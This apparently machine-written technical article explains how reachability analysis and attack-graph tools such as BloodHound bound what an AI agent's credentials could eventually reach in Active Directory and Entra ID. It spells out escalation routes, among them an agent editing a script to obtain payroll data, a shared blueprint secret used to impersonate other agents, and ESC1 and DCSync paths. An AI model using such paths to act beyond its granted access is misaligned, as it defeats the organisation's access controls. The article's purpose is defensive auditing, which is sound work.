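# Automated reachability analysis of directory and cloud permissions, and how far it bounds an AI agent's credential

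## What a credential can do now and what it could come to do

Reachability analysis is a computer security method for working out what the holder of a credential (a password, key, certificate or token that proves an identity to a system) could eventually do. An ordinary permission review covers only what the settings allow now, while reachability analysis also includes the permissions an account could gain by using the ones it has. Security teams run it on cloud platforms and on enterprise directories, the databases that hold an organisation's accounts and groups. AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to call, are another reason to run it, because they hold credentials and nobody specifies their actions in advance.

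Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of tidying its maintenance scripts. The file server won't let the agent's account read the payroll file, but the account can edit a script that runs every night under a different account, payroll-export, which can read the file. If the agent added a step to the script that copied the file into the agent's own folder, it would have the payroll data by morning. Nobody would have changed a permission, and the access rules would have allowed every request.

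A *principal* is any identity that can make requests, such as the agent's account. Its *direct authority* is everything it may do under the current permission settings. The agent's direct authority includes editing the script but not reading the payroll file. A principal's *eventual authority* is everything it could come to do through any sequence of steps open to it, which for the agent includes reading the payroll file.

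The distinction is old. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, separates permission from authority in nearly the same way. Suppose Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice may talk to Bob. If she sends him copies, Bob has the authority to read the text without the permission. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions of both notions, with separate bounds for the current and the eventual case. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, describes a variant in which an agent cannot access sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it, which a review of the agent's own data permissions would miss.

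### Principals, permissions and paths

When a principal makes a request, a system such as AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, checks two things. Authentication uses the credential to establish who is asking, and authorization decides whether that principal may do what it has requested. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the two, since an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

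A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading a particular file or resetting a particular user's password. Administrators seldom grant permissions one at a time. They usually put users into a group and give the group the permission, or they define a role. NIST (the US standards institute) explains that a group is normally a collection of users rather than permissions. In the role-based scheme NIST describes, a role carries privileges, and administrators assign it to users.

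Cloud platforms complicate this a little. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* documentation defines a role as an identity with specific permissions that provides temporary credentials, so a user switches into the role and acts as it. What a user can do through a NIST-style role is part of the user's direct authority, but switching into an AWS role yields a new credential, so whatever that role can do belongs to the user's eventual authority.

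A policy is a document whose rules grant or withhold permissions. AWS denies a request by default. A policy that explicitly allows the request can override that default, but an explicit denial in any policy is final. Large organisations have many policies, and working out which requests they jointly allow is a task suited to logic solvers.

To follow steps from one principal to the next, analysts draw a directed graph: a set of points, or nodes, joined by one-way arrows, or edges. In an attack graph the nodes are identities and resources, and an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A gets control of B, or rights over it. Each arrow has a type, such as "is a member of" or "may reset the password of". A path is a chain of arrows that one can follow from start to finish. The payroll case makes a short one:

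agent's account → *may edit* → nightly script → *runs as* → payroll-export → *may read* → payroll file

The number of arrows does not distinguish direct from eventual authority. If the agent's account belonged to a group, and that group belonged to another group with the right to read the file, the path would also have three arrows. The agent's authority would still be direct, because it could open the file right away, whereas in the payroll case it has to do something first.

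### Three inputs and one output

Before running a search, the analyst must specify the agent's starting credentials, the target, and the kinds of step to include. The search then returns a path from one of those credentials to the target, or reports that it found none.

Let *S* be the set of principals whose credentials the agent holds, *t* the target and *K* the set of permitted edge types. Reach(*S*, *K*) consists of *S* and every node that can be reached from it by following edges of types in *K*. A computer can quickly check whether *t* is in Reach(*S*, *K*), even on a very large graph, because it never has to follow the same edge twice. Adding a type to *K* can enlarge this set but never shrink it, so a finding that *t* is unreachable holds only for the types in *K*, and adding another could overturn it.

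Choosing *K* also involves a judgement about people. The payroll manager is allowed to read the file and could email it to the agent. If "someone with access passes it on" counts as a step, nearly everything in the company becomes reachable and the result is useless. If it does not count, the analysis assumes that nobody can persuade the payroll manager to send the file. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), which put the reachability question into formal terms, addresses the same difficulty. It advises deleting "reliable" subjects from the model before testing, meaning those who could pass on a right but whom the owner trusts not to. That is sensible advice, but it is harder to apply when the agent has a mail account and can ask those people for access.

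### When "no path found" means that no path exists

The inference is sound if the model contains every kind of step that works in the real system and the data behind the graph is complete and up to date. If either condition fails, the analysis can miss a real path (a *false negative*).

The payroll path disappears from a tool's graph if the tool records group memberships and file permissions but has no edge type for "may edit a script that runs as". It also disappears if the tool has that edge type but collected its data through an account with no right to view the settings on that one server. In both cases the output is the same as it would be for a company with no problem. This makes false negatives worse than false positives, because anyone can check a reported path by examining its steps, but a missing path leaves nothing to examine.

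The opposite error is a *false positive*, a reported path that nobody can follow. For example, the server may run only scripts that a second person has signed, or somebody may have switched off the nightly job but left its settings behind. False positives waste investigators' time, and people soon stop reading reports full of them.

An analyst who wants a reliable "no" will accept some false positives. The analyst can therefore use an *over-approximation*, a model that includes every real path and perhaps some unreal ones. If the model has no path to the target, the real system has none either. A conservative bound can give "a reliable 'no' or 'maybe'" (Miller and Shapiro), but never a reliable "yes". In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use the term in the same sense for a bound on what an agent's permissions could grow into. They do not claim that each effect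 inside the bound must occur in some run of the agent.

A graph in which everything connects to everything is an over-approximation, but making one tight enough to be useful is hard. Miller and Shapiro classify bounds by the evidence they use. A bound can rest on the arrangement of permissions alone, which amounts to assuming that every program is hostile. It can also take into account how particular programs behave, such as a review gate rejecting script edits that lack a human signature, and so rule out more paths. The tighter bound then holds only as long as the gate works.

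Some steps need two things at once, such as a login that requires both a password and a second factor, but an arrow in a simple graph has only one starting point. Drawing the arrow from the password alone overstates what an agent can reach, while leaving it out misses the case where the agent obtains both.

Published models sometimes mix cautious and incautious choices, so a reader has to check each one. For example, Parisel's graph of agents that can influence one another cautiously treats any communication channel between two agents as running both ways, because a reply can carry influence back to whoever delegated the task. But the graph includes an arrow only when a score for the pair reaches a threshold that the company's policy owner picks, and raising the threshold can remove arrows. A missing path therefore rules out only high-scoring influence.

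### Why there is no general method

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the reachability question for every protection system. Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program), a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands check for certain rights, then add or delete rights or create or destroy subjects and objects. A starting table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands ever puts that right into a cell that lacked it. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A subject represents each square of the machine's tape, and a right that the subject holds over itself represents the symbol written there. The machine reaches its final state exactly when a particular right enters a cell that lacked it. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary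 Turing machine reaches its final state, so none can decide safety in general.

The result shows only that one can design rules for which the question is undecidable, though Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take it to mean that the question is never decidable. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides it for systems in which each command performs a single operation, a class they admitted was too restricted to be realistic. They also showed that the question is decidable when no command creates new subjects or objects, although it is still very hard in the worst case. In the same year, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security one can decide in time proportional to its size.

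Each practical tool works with a fixed set of rules for one product, such as a particular directory or cloud, and searches a snapshot of that product's settings. The search always finishes, but its answer covers only the snapshot and the rules built into the tool.

The 1976 model already covers the payroll case. In one of its examples, a command lets one subject read a file through another subject that has the right to read it. The command adds the read right to the reader's cell and immediately deletes it, so the table is the same before and after. Harrison and colleagues still count this as a leak, because the data can move while the right is there.

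### Why an agent's credential raises the question

Ordinary software has held excessive permissions for decades. Miller and Shapiro's example is a game of solitaire, which needs a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for saved games, yet runs with all of the user's authority and could read the user's email. A legitimate copy doesn't, because nothing in its code reads email. An analyst of a conventional program can therefore examine its code as well as its permissions, and in principle anyone can read the code to see which requests the program will ever make.

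With an agent, that evidence mostly disappears. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) contrast conventional distributed systems, in which code fixes the sequence of calls, with agents, which work out the sequence while running, from text that mixes instructions with whatever they have just read. A user typically supplies a goal and the agent picks the operations, and two routes to the same goal may touch different files and services. The company's list of tasks for the agent therefore describes what the company hopes for but does not limit the agent's steps. The agent can go beyond the list without bad intentions. Text in a document it reads may steer it, or it may hit an error on the expected route and find that editing the nightly script completes the task.

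Watching the agent at work does not show everything it could do either. Zhou and Zhang point out that a normal run can leave excessive access unused, and they want evaluations to cover the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as the behaviour testers observe. A hundred clean runs of the script-tidying agent would show how it usually behaves, but its route to the payroll file would still exist.

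Reachability analysis gives an upper bound on what an agent could do with its credential, not a forecast of what it will do. It therefore treats a helpful agent the same way as an attacker, even though many agents could not follow a long attack path if they tried, and some run inside software that offers them only a few tools. Zhang and Zhang separate an agent's competence (what it can plan), its affordances (the actions its surrounding software offers) and its authority (the effects the systems around it will permit). All three limit what happens in practice, but reachability analysis measures only authority. Competence and affordances can grow after deployment, when someone swaps in a stronger model or adds a tool, while the old credential stays valid, so a limit that rests on either of them needs checking again after each such change. A company may reasonably accept the risk of a reachable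 target, but it first has to know the target is reachable.

The inputs determine the order of the work. The analyst first lists the agent's credentials and its delegated grants, the consents that let it act for a user, and then searches the directory as a graph. For cloud policies, the analyst checks which single requests they allow, then follows the requests that change permissions or yield new credentials. Some applications decide access from stored relationships between users and objects, and those need their own graph search. Only after these steps can the analyst join the systems into one graph and place the agent in it, which is necessary because a path may start in one system and end in another. The analyst then looks for paths that the joined graph leaves out, cuts the paths that matter, and sets limits that hold however many steps the agent takes. Evidence on how well agents find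 and use such paths helps to decide which of the remaining ones are urgent. The written result has to record what the model covered and which changes should trigger a fresh analysis.

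## Listing the credentials and delegated grants an agent starts with

The search begins from *S*, the set of principals whose credentials the agent holds. If the analyst leaves one out, the search never follows the paths that start there. An employee usually has one account, and perhaps a second for administration. An agent's list is harder to complete because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the software that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

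### Where the credentials are

Suppose the script-tidying agent runs on a virtual machine in the cloud. Its own account is the obvious entry on the list. The machine often has a role too, which an administrator attached so that programs on the machine could request the role's temporary credentials from the cloud platform. An agent that can run commands can also request them, so the role belongs on the list even if it was attached years ago for a backup job.

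The agent may also find tokens in its environment. Developers often pass keys to programs through environment variables or configuration files, and command-line tools tend to save logins in the user's home folder. An agent that can open files can read whatever its operating-system account can read, so the analyst should search for secrets while signed in as that account.

Tool servers, the separate programs that carry out an agent's calls, can also hold credentials. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. A tool server for a ticketing system holds its own token for that system. If the server runs on another machine and offers only "create a ticket", the agent can use the token only to create tickets. If it runs on the same machine under the same account as the agent, the agent may be able to read the token and use all of its permissions.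 This arrangement may be common, since Surapani and colleagues cite research by Bühler and others that found MCP servers frequently running with broad access to their host. An analyst who wants to be sure that an agent cannot reach something counts the server's whole token as the agent's. Counting only the operations that the server offers gives a tighter bound, but it holds only if the server keeps the token out of the agent's reach.

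Some agents also use a person's identity. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building product, that connect to other services with the credentials of whoever made them, not those of the person using them. Workflows in Power Automate, Microsoft's automation service, can likewise run through connections that somebody set up earlier. In both cases *S* has to include the person whose credentials the connection uses, who may have forgotten that it exists.

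### How a user grants access through OAuth

People also give agents access to their own data, usually through OAuth, an open standard that lets an application use someone's data without that person's password. Suppose Dana wants an assistant to sort her mail, and her company uses Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory. The grant goes like this:

1. A developer registers the assistant as a *client*, meaning an application that will ask for access.
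2. Dana signs in, and the client requests a *scope*, a named permission such as Mail.Read.
3. Entra ID displays a consent prompt with the requested permissions and the publisher's name. Dana accepts, and Entra ID stores a record of her consent.
4. Entra ID issues an *access token*, which the client attaches to its requests to the mail service. It expires soon, often within an hour or so.
5. If Dana also agreed to offline access, the client receives a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens when she is away.

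The access token is the least important item to list because it soon expires. The consent record, the refresh token and the client's own secret last longer. In an extreme case from the security firm Compass Security's tests of Microsoft's agent accounts, reported in *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), the agent's access token expired after 599 seconds, while the secret that the tester had added to obtain it was valid for a year.

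Asking employees which applications they have approved would not produce a complete list, because Microsoft lets an administrator consent for a whole organisation and lets the owner of a service preauthorize a client. In either case, users never see a prompt for those permissions. An employee may therefore have an assistant connected to her mailbox without having approved it.

### One mailbox or five thousand

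Dana's grant is a *delegated permission*, which lets the application act for a signed-in user but do nothing that user couldn't do. With an *application permission*, the application signs in as itself, without a user, and can access all the data the permission names, often for the whole tenant (one organisation's separate instance of the cloud directory and its services). Microsoft illustrates the difference with Files.Read.All, which exists in both forms. The delegated form lets an application read only the files the signed-in user can open, while the application form lets it read every file in the tenant.

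A delegated permission from a user lets an agent do only what the permission covers and that user may also do. An application permission lets the agent do everything the permission covers across the tenant. An agent with delegated grants from several users can do anything that at least one of those grants allows.

In a tenant of 5,000 mailboxes, the mail assistant's reach depends on which kind of access it has:

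| What the agent holds | Mailboxes it can read |
|---|---|
| Delegated mail permission from Dana, who has no shared mailboxes | 1 |
| Delegated mail permission from 40 users like Dana, with a refresh token for each | 40 |
| Access that an administrator gave it in Exchange Online for 12 named mailboxes | 12 |
| Application mail permission | 5,000 |

If an administrator consents to the delegated permission for everybody, the assistant still needs each user to sign in, so its reach does not immediately grow to 5,000 mailboxes. Each employee who signs in adds a mailbox without seeing a consent prompt. The number of reachable mailboxes can grow with no new entry in the list of grants, so the analyst should either count the refresh tokens or assume that everyone will sign in.

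Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* (2025) reports that users in tenants with Microsoft's recommended setting can no longer approve certain file, site and mail permissions themselves. Dana would probably need an administrator's approval today. An inventory should still look for grants that predate the change.

A delegated permission is limited by what its user can do, so if a senior administrator lets an application act in the directory on their behalf, the intersection of the grant and the administrator's own permissions can be very large. The figure of 1 for Dana counts only direct authority. If other services send password-reset links to her mailbox, the agent could also gain control of her accounts on those services.

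The same agent may hold both delegated permissions and permissions of its own. Microsoft says that an agent in its Agent Service gets a token carrying the user's delegated permissions when it works for a user, but relies on its own role assignments and application permissions when it runs unattended. The analyst has to list both, even if the company mostly uses the agent with a user present.

### Who can add a secret

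An application in Entra ID is represented by two kinds of object. The *application object*, or app registration, belongs to the tenant where the developer created it and normally holds the credentials. The *service principal* is the identity the application uses in a particular tenant, and it holds the permissions there. An application that 20 companies use has one app registration and 20 service principals.

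Anyone who can add a secret to the app registration can sign in as the service principal and use its permissions. They don't need to steal the existing secret, which the application can keep using. The owners of an app registration can add secrets. *AZOwns*, by SpecterOps, which makes the widely used attack-graph program BloodHound, treats ownership of a directory object as enough for almost any abuse of it. According to Compass Security, low-privileged users or junior administrators sometimes own applications with powerful permissions. For example, a developer who registered a small reporting tool may still own it after someone has given it access to every mailbox.

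For each application on the list, the analyst records its owners and anyone else who can change its credentials. The analyst also checks which app registrations the agent's own account owns, because the agent can create a credential for any of them even if it doesn't hold one yet. Each ownership is therefore an arrow in the attack graph, and the application's permissions are part of the agent's eventual authority.

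A review of group memberships shows almost none of the credentials and grants an agent starts with. The reviewer opens the script-tidying agent's account, finds a single group for script maintainers and approves it. Delegated grants are separate records that tie a client to a user or to the whole organisation, while application permissions are assignments on a service principal. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Report Delegated Permission Assignments for Users and Apps* (2024) therefore uses a separate query for each. Microsoft's *List oauth2PermissionGrants (delegated permission grants)* says that new, changed or deleted grants may take time to appear in the results. None of these records would reveal a cloud role on the machine or a token in a configuration file.

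### The 2024 intrusion at Microsoft

In January 2024 Microsoft found that attackers had been reading its corporate email. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024), the attackers guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant that lacked multifactor authentication. From there they compromised an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.

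They also created new applications, and a new user account to consent to them in the corporate environment. Then they used the old test application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service.

SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024) reconstructs why each step was necessary. The new user's consent created a service principal in the corporate tenant for each of the attackers' applications. Secrets that the attackers added in the test tenant then worked in the corporate one. But users cannot consent to more privileges than they possess, so the new user could not have handed over everyone's mail. That power had to come from the old test application:

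test account → *compromises* → test application → *runs as* → its service principal in the corporate tenant → *may grant roles to applications* → attackers' service principals → *may read* → corporate mailboxes

Microsoft did not name the permission that made the old application so powerful. SpecterOps' *AZMGGrantAppRoles* lists two application permissions, AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All and RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory, that let a service principal grant roles to applications. Either would explain the application's power, but so might a powerful directory role.

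If the application had one of those permissions, an administrator who listed application permissions in the corporate tenant before the attack would have found a test application, probably unused, that could give any application access to anything. A search for applications with access to mail could easily have missed it, because the old application could give others that access without having it itself.

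The corporate list would also have been incomplete because it would have contained the service principal but not the app registration, with its credentials and owners, which was in the test tenant. The account without multifactor authentication was there too. For an application that comes from another tenant, the analyst needs an inventory of that tenant as well, or has to assume that someone there could misuse the application. A customer usually can't inspect a vendor's tenant, and so has to assume that misuse is possible.

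Microsoft advised other organisations to audit the privileges of all their users and service principals, especially identities that are unknown or no longer in use. It also advised checking Exchange Online for the ApplicationImpersonation role, which lets its holder do whatever a mailbox's user could do. Exchange manages that role itself, so reviewing only the consent records in Entra ID will not reveal it.

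### What agent identities change

Microsoft has since introduced accounts made for AI agents. Entra Agent ID became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). It builds on the application model, but each credential covers more identities.

A *blueprint* replaces the app registration, and a *blueprint principal* represents it in each tenant. Under the blueprint, individual agents act as service principals called *agent identities*. Each agent identity can also have a user account for systems that accept only users. An analyst may therefore need to enter one agent as two principals, the agent identity and the user account, which has its own mailbox and group memberships.

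Only the blueprint holds credentials. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), software uses the blueprint's credential to get a token for the blueprint principal, then exchanges that for a token as the agent identity. This makes the list easier to compile, since there is only one place to look for secrets, but it also means that one secret gives access to every agent made from the blueprint. Microsoft's example is a "Sales Assistant Agent" with separate identities for five sales teams. If the software that runs the North America agent can read the blueprint's secret, that agent can act as the other four as well, and *S* has to include all five. Datadog puts the maximum at 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant. Microsoft applies that cap only to outside platforms that work without a signed-in user, and exempts its own products Foundry and Copilot Studio.

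Permissions are harder to see than before. An administrator can grant a permission once, to the blueprint principal, and every agent identity below it inherits that permission if the blueprint allows it. An agent's effective permissions are therefore

direct grants ∪ (permissions the blueprint lets agents inherit ∩ permissions granted to the blueprint principal).

Compass Security found that querying an agent identity does not return its inherited permissions, so a reviewer may see no permissions for an agent that can read every group in the company.

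The list of identities can also grow. In Compass Security's tests, the blueprint principal could always create new agent identities, even when neither the administration portal nor the API listed that permission. A blueprint may come from another company, which then keeps the blueprint's credential. Anyone with that credential can create a new agent in the customer's tenant and immediately use the inherited permissions. For an upper bound, the analyst should treat the blueprint as the starting principal and count everything a new agent would inherit as part of its access.

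Microsoft prevents administrators from giving agents its most powerful roles and permissions, including Global Administrator, the role with control of the whole directory. But when Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to an agent identity, Entra ID blocked only 97, and the firm classed six of the 944 it allowed as dangerous. Entra ID blocked Application.ReadWrite.All, for instance, but accepted Application.ReadUpdate.All, which still lets its holder add credentials to other applications. The tester found no restrictions on roles for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, so an agent can be the owner of cloud resources. The list of blocked permissions that Microsoft published during the preview included Chat.Read.All and Files.Read.All but not Mail.Read, so it did not rule out the 5,000-mailbox case.

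Compass Security also ran about 460 tests of who can change these objects, of which only 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners and holders of two directory roles, Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator, could do everything the tester tried on a blueprint, including adding credentials. The Application Administrator role, which an analyst would normally watch closely, gave no control over agent objects. In one demonstration, the tester started as a blueprint's owner, acted as one of its agents and used that agent's permissions to become Global Administrator. The block on giving agents that role did not prevent this, because the agent gave the role to a person.

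Microsoft also lists AI Administrator among the roles that an administrator may assign to agents. If the role works for an agent as it did for the people in Compass Security's tests, an agent that holds it could add a secret to any blueprint in the tenant and then act as any of that blueprint's agents. An administrator who assigned the role so an agent could manage AI settings might not expect that. These are one firm's results from the first half of 2026, and Microsoft expects its lists of allowed roles and permissions to change, so an analyst should repeat the checks rather than rely on the counts.

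### What attack-graph collectors record

The attack-graph program BloodHound can do part of this work through AzureHound, its collector for Entra ID and Azure. SpecterOps' *AzureHound Data Collection and Permissions* lists the data AzureHound gathers, including applications and service principals with their owners, directory role assignments, and application permissions. The list also includes federated credentials, which let an application sign in with a token from another identity system, but not delegated permission grants.

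The collected data would include the mail assistant's application permission for 5,000 mailboxes, though the program may not draw an arrow for it. Dana's grant would be missing, so an analyst who asked whether the assistant could reach Dana's mailbox would get "no path found", a false negative. Exporting the delegated grants separately and adding them to the graph would fix this.

AzureHound also collects only what its own account can read. If an administrator gives that account access to only one Azure subscription (a billing and management unit), the collector skips the others and logs no error. The results could therefore omit a role on the agent's virtual machine.

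SpecterOps released an agent extension for the commercial edition of BloodHound in July 2026. According to Shamir, it covers blueprints, agent identities and their owners, and links each agent identity to its service principal in the existing graph. It also covers Copilot Studio agents that act with their maker's credentials, but links an agent to its maker only after confirming how the agent signs in. It leaves out several relationships that SpecterOps can't yet collect reliably, including who shares a connection and which identities a connection can use.

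Shamir defends the omissions by arguing that an attack graph is useful only if its arrows mean something definite. That makes sense for a security team deciding what to fix first, since it keeps false positives down. But it makes the graph an under-approximation, so an analyst who wants to bound what an agent could reach has to add the missing relationships back, for instance by assuming that everyone who can edit a workflow can use all of its connections.

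## Turning an enterprise directory into a graph and searching it

An agent's credentials often include an account in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service for Windows networks. Its central database stores an organisation's users, computers and groups as objects in a *domain*, and administrators sort these objects into organisational units, which work like folders. Groups can contain other groups. One group, Domain Admins, has full control of every object in the domain. Servers called domain controllers run the database and check sign-ins. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Active Directory. Active Directory is separate from the cloud directory Entra ID, though many companies link the two.

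### The identity snowball

When someone signs in to a Windows computer, a domain controller gives the computer a ticket. The computer uses the ticket to make requests for that person, so they don't have to retype their password for every server. Anyone who controls the computer can use the ticket too.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) named the *identity snowball attack*, in which an attacker takes over one computer and acts as the users logged on to it. If any of them administers other computers, the attacker takes those over too and repeats the process with the users logged on there. The attack works because identity services typically trust a computer to act for whoever has logged on, so it doesn't depend on a flaw in Kerberos, the protocol that issues authentication tickets.

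Heat-ray, a research system from Microsoft, represents the problem as an attack graph of computers, accounts and groups. The researchers built the graph from 8.5 days of data, collected in March 2007, on one large organisation. It had 351,919 nodes and these edges:

| Edge type | Number |
|---|---|
| Account → group it belongs to | 3,695,878 |
| Group → computer it administers | 380,320 |
| Account → computer it administers | 309,182 |
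| Computer → account that logged on to it | 130,796 |

Logins make up less than 3% of the edges, but they are the only ones that leave a computer, so without them every path would end at the first computer it reached.

The researchers sampled 1,000 of the computers that somebody had logged on to during that period. From 981 of them, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others. This result assumes that anyone who logged on to a computer once will do so again, which favours the attacker. Dunagan and colleagues also tested the opposite assumption, that tickets vanish right after each login and no login ever recurs. From 100 sampled computers, the median attacker still reached over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days. The attacker's wide reach therefore didn't depend on the first assumption, although the study covers only one organisation.

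### BloodHound's first model

Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released BloodHound in 2016. They credited Heat-ray and the 2014 work of Emmanuel Gras and Lucas Bouillot, who used graph theory and Active Directory permissions to work out who could become a domain administrator.

According to Robbins (2025), in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*, the first model had only three kinds of node (users, groups and computers) and three kinds of edge:

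- *MemberOf* runs from a user, computer or group to a group that it belongs to.
- *AdminTo* runs from a user or group to a computer that it administers.
- *HasSession* runs from a computer to a user who has logged on to it.

His own design page from August 2016, *BloodHound Graph Design*, also lists domains as nodes, but the edges are the same.

Robbins attributes much of the tool's early success to how well these few types connect. A computer leads to a user, the user to a group and the group to another computer, so a path can continue for as long as the organisation's settings allow. He warns people who extend the graph against adding pairs of nodes that link only to each other, because no path can pass through them to the rest of the graph.

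The model is now much larger. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* lists 53 edge types that a search can follow in Active Directory and 37 in Microsoft's cloud. Each new type can only add to the paths a search finds, so a search that found no path in a company's directory in 2016 could find one today even if the company had changed no settings.

### What the collector reads

SharpHound, BloodHound's collector for Active Directory, gathers group memberships, permissions on directory objects, local administrators and logon sessions. Collecting most of this requires few rights. Robbins (2017) noted in *BloodHound 1.3* that by default every authenticated user can read the permissions on every object in the directory. Robbins, Vazarkar and Schroeder added in *Finding Our Path*, slides from 2019 or later, that an unprivileged user could also list the sessions and local group members on remote servers.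 An AI agent's account is an authenticated user, so an agent that can run programs may be able to collect much of the same data.

Permission to query sessions and local groups depends on the version of Windows and on each computer's settings. The analyst should check how many computers responded, because one that was switched off or rejected the query adds no *AdminTo* or *HasSession* edges and looks the same in the graph as a computer that nobody administers or uses.

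Heat-ray took its login data from the domain controllers' records of the tickets they had issued. Those records covered the whole period, and a compromised computer could not falsify them. The lists of administrators came from scans of the computers themselves, so a compromised computer could have supplied a false list.

Nodes also need unique identifiers. BloodHound originally used names such as "DOMAIN ADMINS@CONTOSO.COM", but these turned out not to be unique, and it now mostly uses the security identifiers that Windows assigns. If two accounts shared a name, the graph would merge them into one node, and a path could enter through one account and leave through the other.

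### How a permission becomes an edge

Every object in Active Directory has a list of *access-control entries*. Each entry names a principal and a right, and allows or denies it. Suppose an entry on Bob's account lets the Service Desk group reset his password without knowing the old one. BloodHound turns it into one edge:

Service Desk → *ForceChangePassword* → Bob

The entry is stored on Bob's account, but the arrow runs from Service Desk to Bob because Service Desk has control over his account. A member of Service Desk could change Bob's password, sign in as him and use everything he has access to, so a path that reaches Bob can continue along any of his outgoing edges.

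The 2017 release added seven edge types of this sort. They include full control of an object, the right to change its owner, and the right to add entries to its access control list. Someone who can add entries can grant themselves full control.

Group membership shows why direction matters. The arrow runs from the user to the group because a member gains the group's rights. An arrow the other way would mean that whoever controls a group controls its members, which Robbins points out is false. Full control of Domain Admins doesn't let someone sign in as an existing domain administrator, but it does let them add their own account to the group. The graph represents this with an arrow from their account to the group, followed by the group's own arrows.

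*HasSession* points from the computer to the logged-on user because the computer holds the user's credentials, so whoever controls it can act as that user.

If the analyst allows only *MemberOf* edges, the search returns the groups whose permissions the agent already has, which is what an ordinary access review would cover. Finding the agent's eventual authority requires the other edge types as well.

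### Predicting a decision without modelling the system

When someone makes a request, Windows evaluates the access-control list entry by entry. Robbins writes of BloodHound that "we are modeling the outcome of the authorization decision system". An edge is a prediction that the system will allow a certain step. BloodHound doesn't reproduce the evaluation itself, and it has no nodes for the entries, the lists or the component of Windows that evaluates them.

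The designers therefore had to decide which details affect the prediction enough to include. They left out entries that deny access, which they had rarely seen in practice, and firewall rules, which SharpHound can't collect, so some predicted steps will fail.

Cloud roles make prediction harder because several settings decide the outcome. In Robbins's example, a user named Bob holds the Application Administrator role in Entra ID, which lets him add secrets to applications and so sign in as them. To predict whether Entra ID will let Bob add a secret to a particular service principal, the model must include his role, the *scope* of the role assignment (the part of the directory it applies to) and the service principal's location.

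One could draw these settings as a chain:

Bob → *has* → role assignment → *applies to* → tenant → *contains* → service principal

The arrows all describe real settings, but a search can't rely on the chain to show who can add a secret, because the same chain exists for a user whose role only allows reading reports. Leaving harmless roles out of the graph would fix the search, but administrators also use BloodHound to look up who holds each role.

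BloodHound avoids the problem by distinguishing two sorts of edge. A search may cross a *traversable* edge, and it ignores a *non-traversable* one, which is there only to record a setting. In the example, Bob's link to the role assignment and the assignment's links to the role and the tenant are non-traversable. After loading the data, the program runs a stage called *post-processing*, which looks for combinations of settings that permit an attack and adds a traversable edge for each. The results for Bob depend on his assignment:

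| Bob's role | Scope | Traversable edge that post-processing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Application Administrator | Whole tenant | From Bob to every service principal in the tenant |
| Application Administrator | One service principal | From Bob to that service principal |
| A role that can't be abused | Any | None |

Before version 5.9.0, BloodHound drew an edge from every role holder to every application that the holder could add a secret to. With 10 holders and 2,000 applications, that made 20,000 edges. According to SpecterOps (2024), that release changed the edges to start at the role, so the same case needs 10 edges from users to the role and 2,000 from the role to the applications. An assignment that covers only one application still needs its own edge, because using those 2,000 edges would overstate the holder's reach.

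### Steps that need several conditions

Post-processing also handles steps that need two rights at once. In Active Directory, for example, the rights *GetChanges* and *GetChangesAll* together let their holder copy password data from a domain controller. BloodHound stores each as a non-traversable edge and adds a traversable edge, *DCSync*, for a principal that has both.

However, the stage uses the settings recorded at collection, and an attack may change them. Suppose an agent's account has neither right but can add itself to two groups, one with *GetChanges* and the other with *GetChangesAll*. After joining both, it could copy the password data. No principal in the snapshot has both rights, so a rule that requires one principal to hold both adds no *DCSync* edge, and the search reaches the two groups but not the password data. An analyst who wants an upper bound can add a rule for this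 case, or treat either right as sufficient and accept some false positives.

Certificates involve even more conditions. Many companies run Microsoft's certificate service, which issues certificates that people can sign in with. A misconfiguration that researchers call ESC1 lets a user obtain a certificate in somebody else's name. The user must have the right to request that type of certificate, the type must allow sign-in and let the requester choose the name, nobody has to approve the request, and the domain must trust the server that issues it. BloodHound checks all of this and draws a single edge from the user to the domain, because drawing one to every other user, though just as accurate, could mean millions of edges in a large company.

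Robbins's first draft of the ESC1 model recognised only users who held the request right themselves. Companies usually grant that right to groups, often nested inside other groups, so the draft would have missed everyone who got it through a group.

Merging so much into one edge hides the settings that caused it, so BloodHound keeps the underlying nodes and edges and displays them under "Composition". An administrator can then see which certificate type to change.

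### Finding a shortest path

With the traversable edges in place, the question of what the agent can reach becomes a standard graph problem. *Breadth-first search*, the textbook method, starts with a queue containing the agent's principals:

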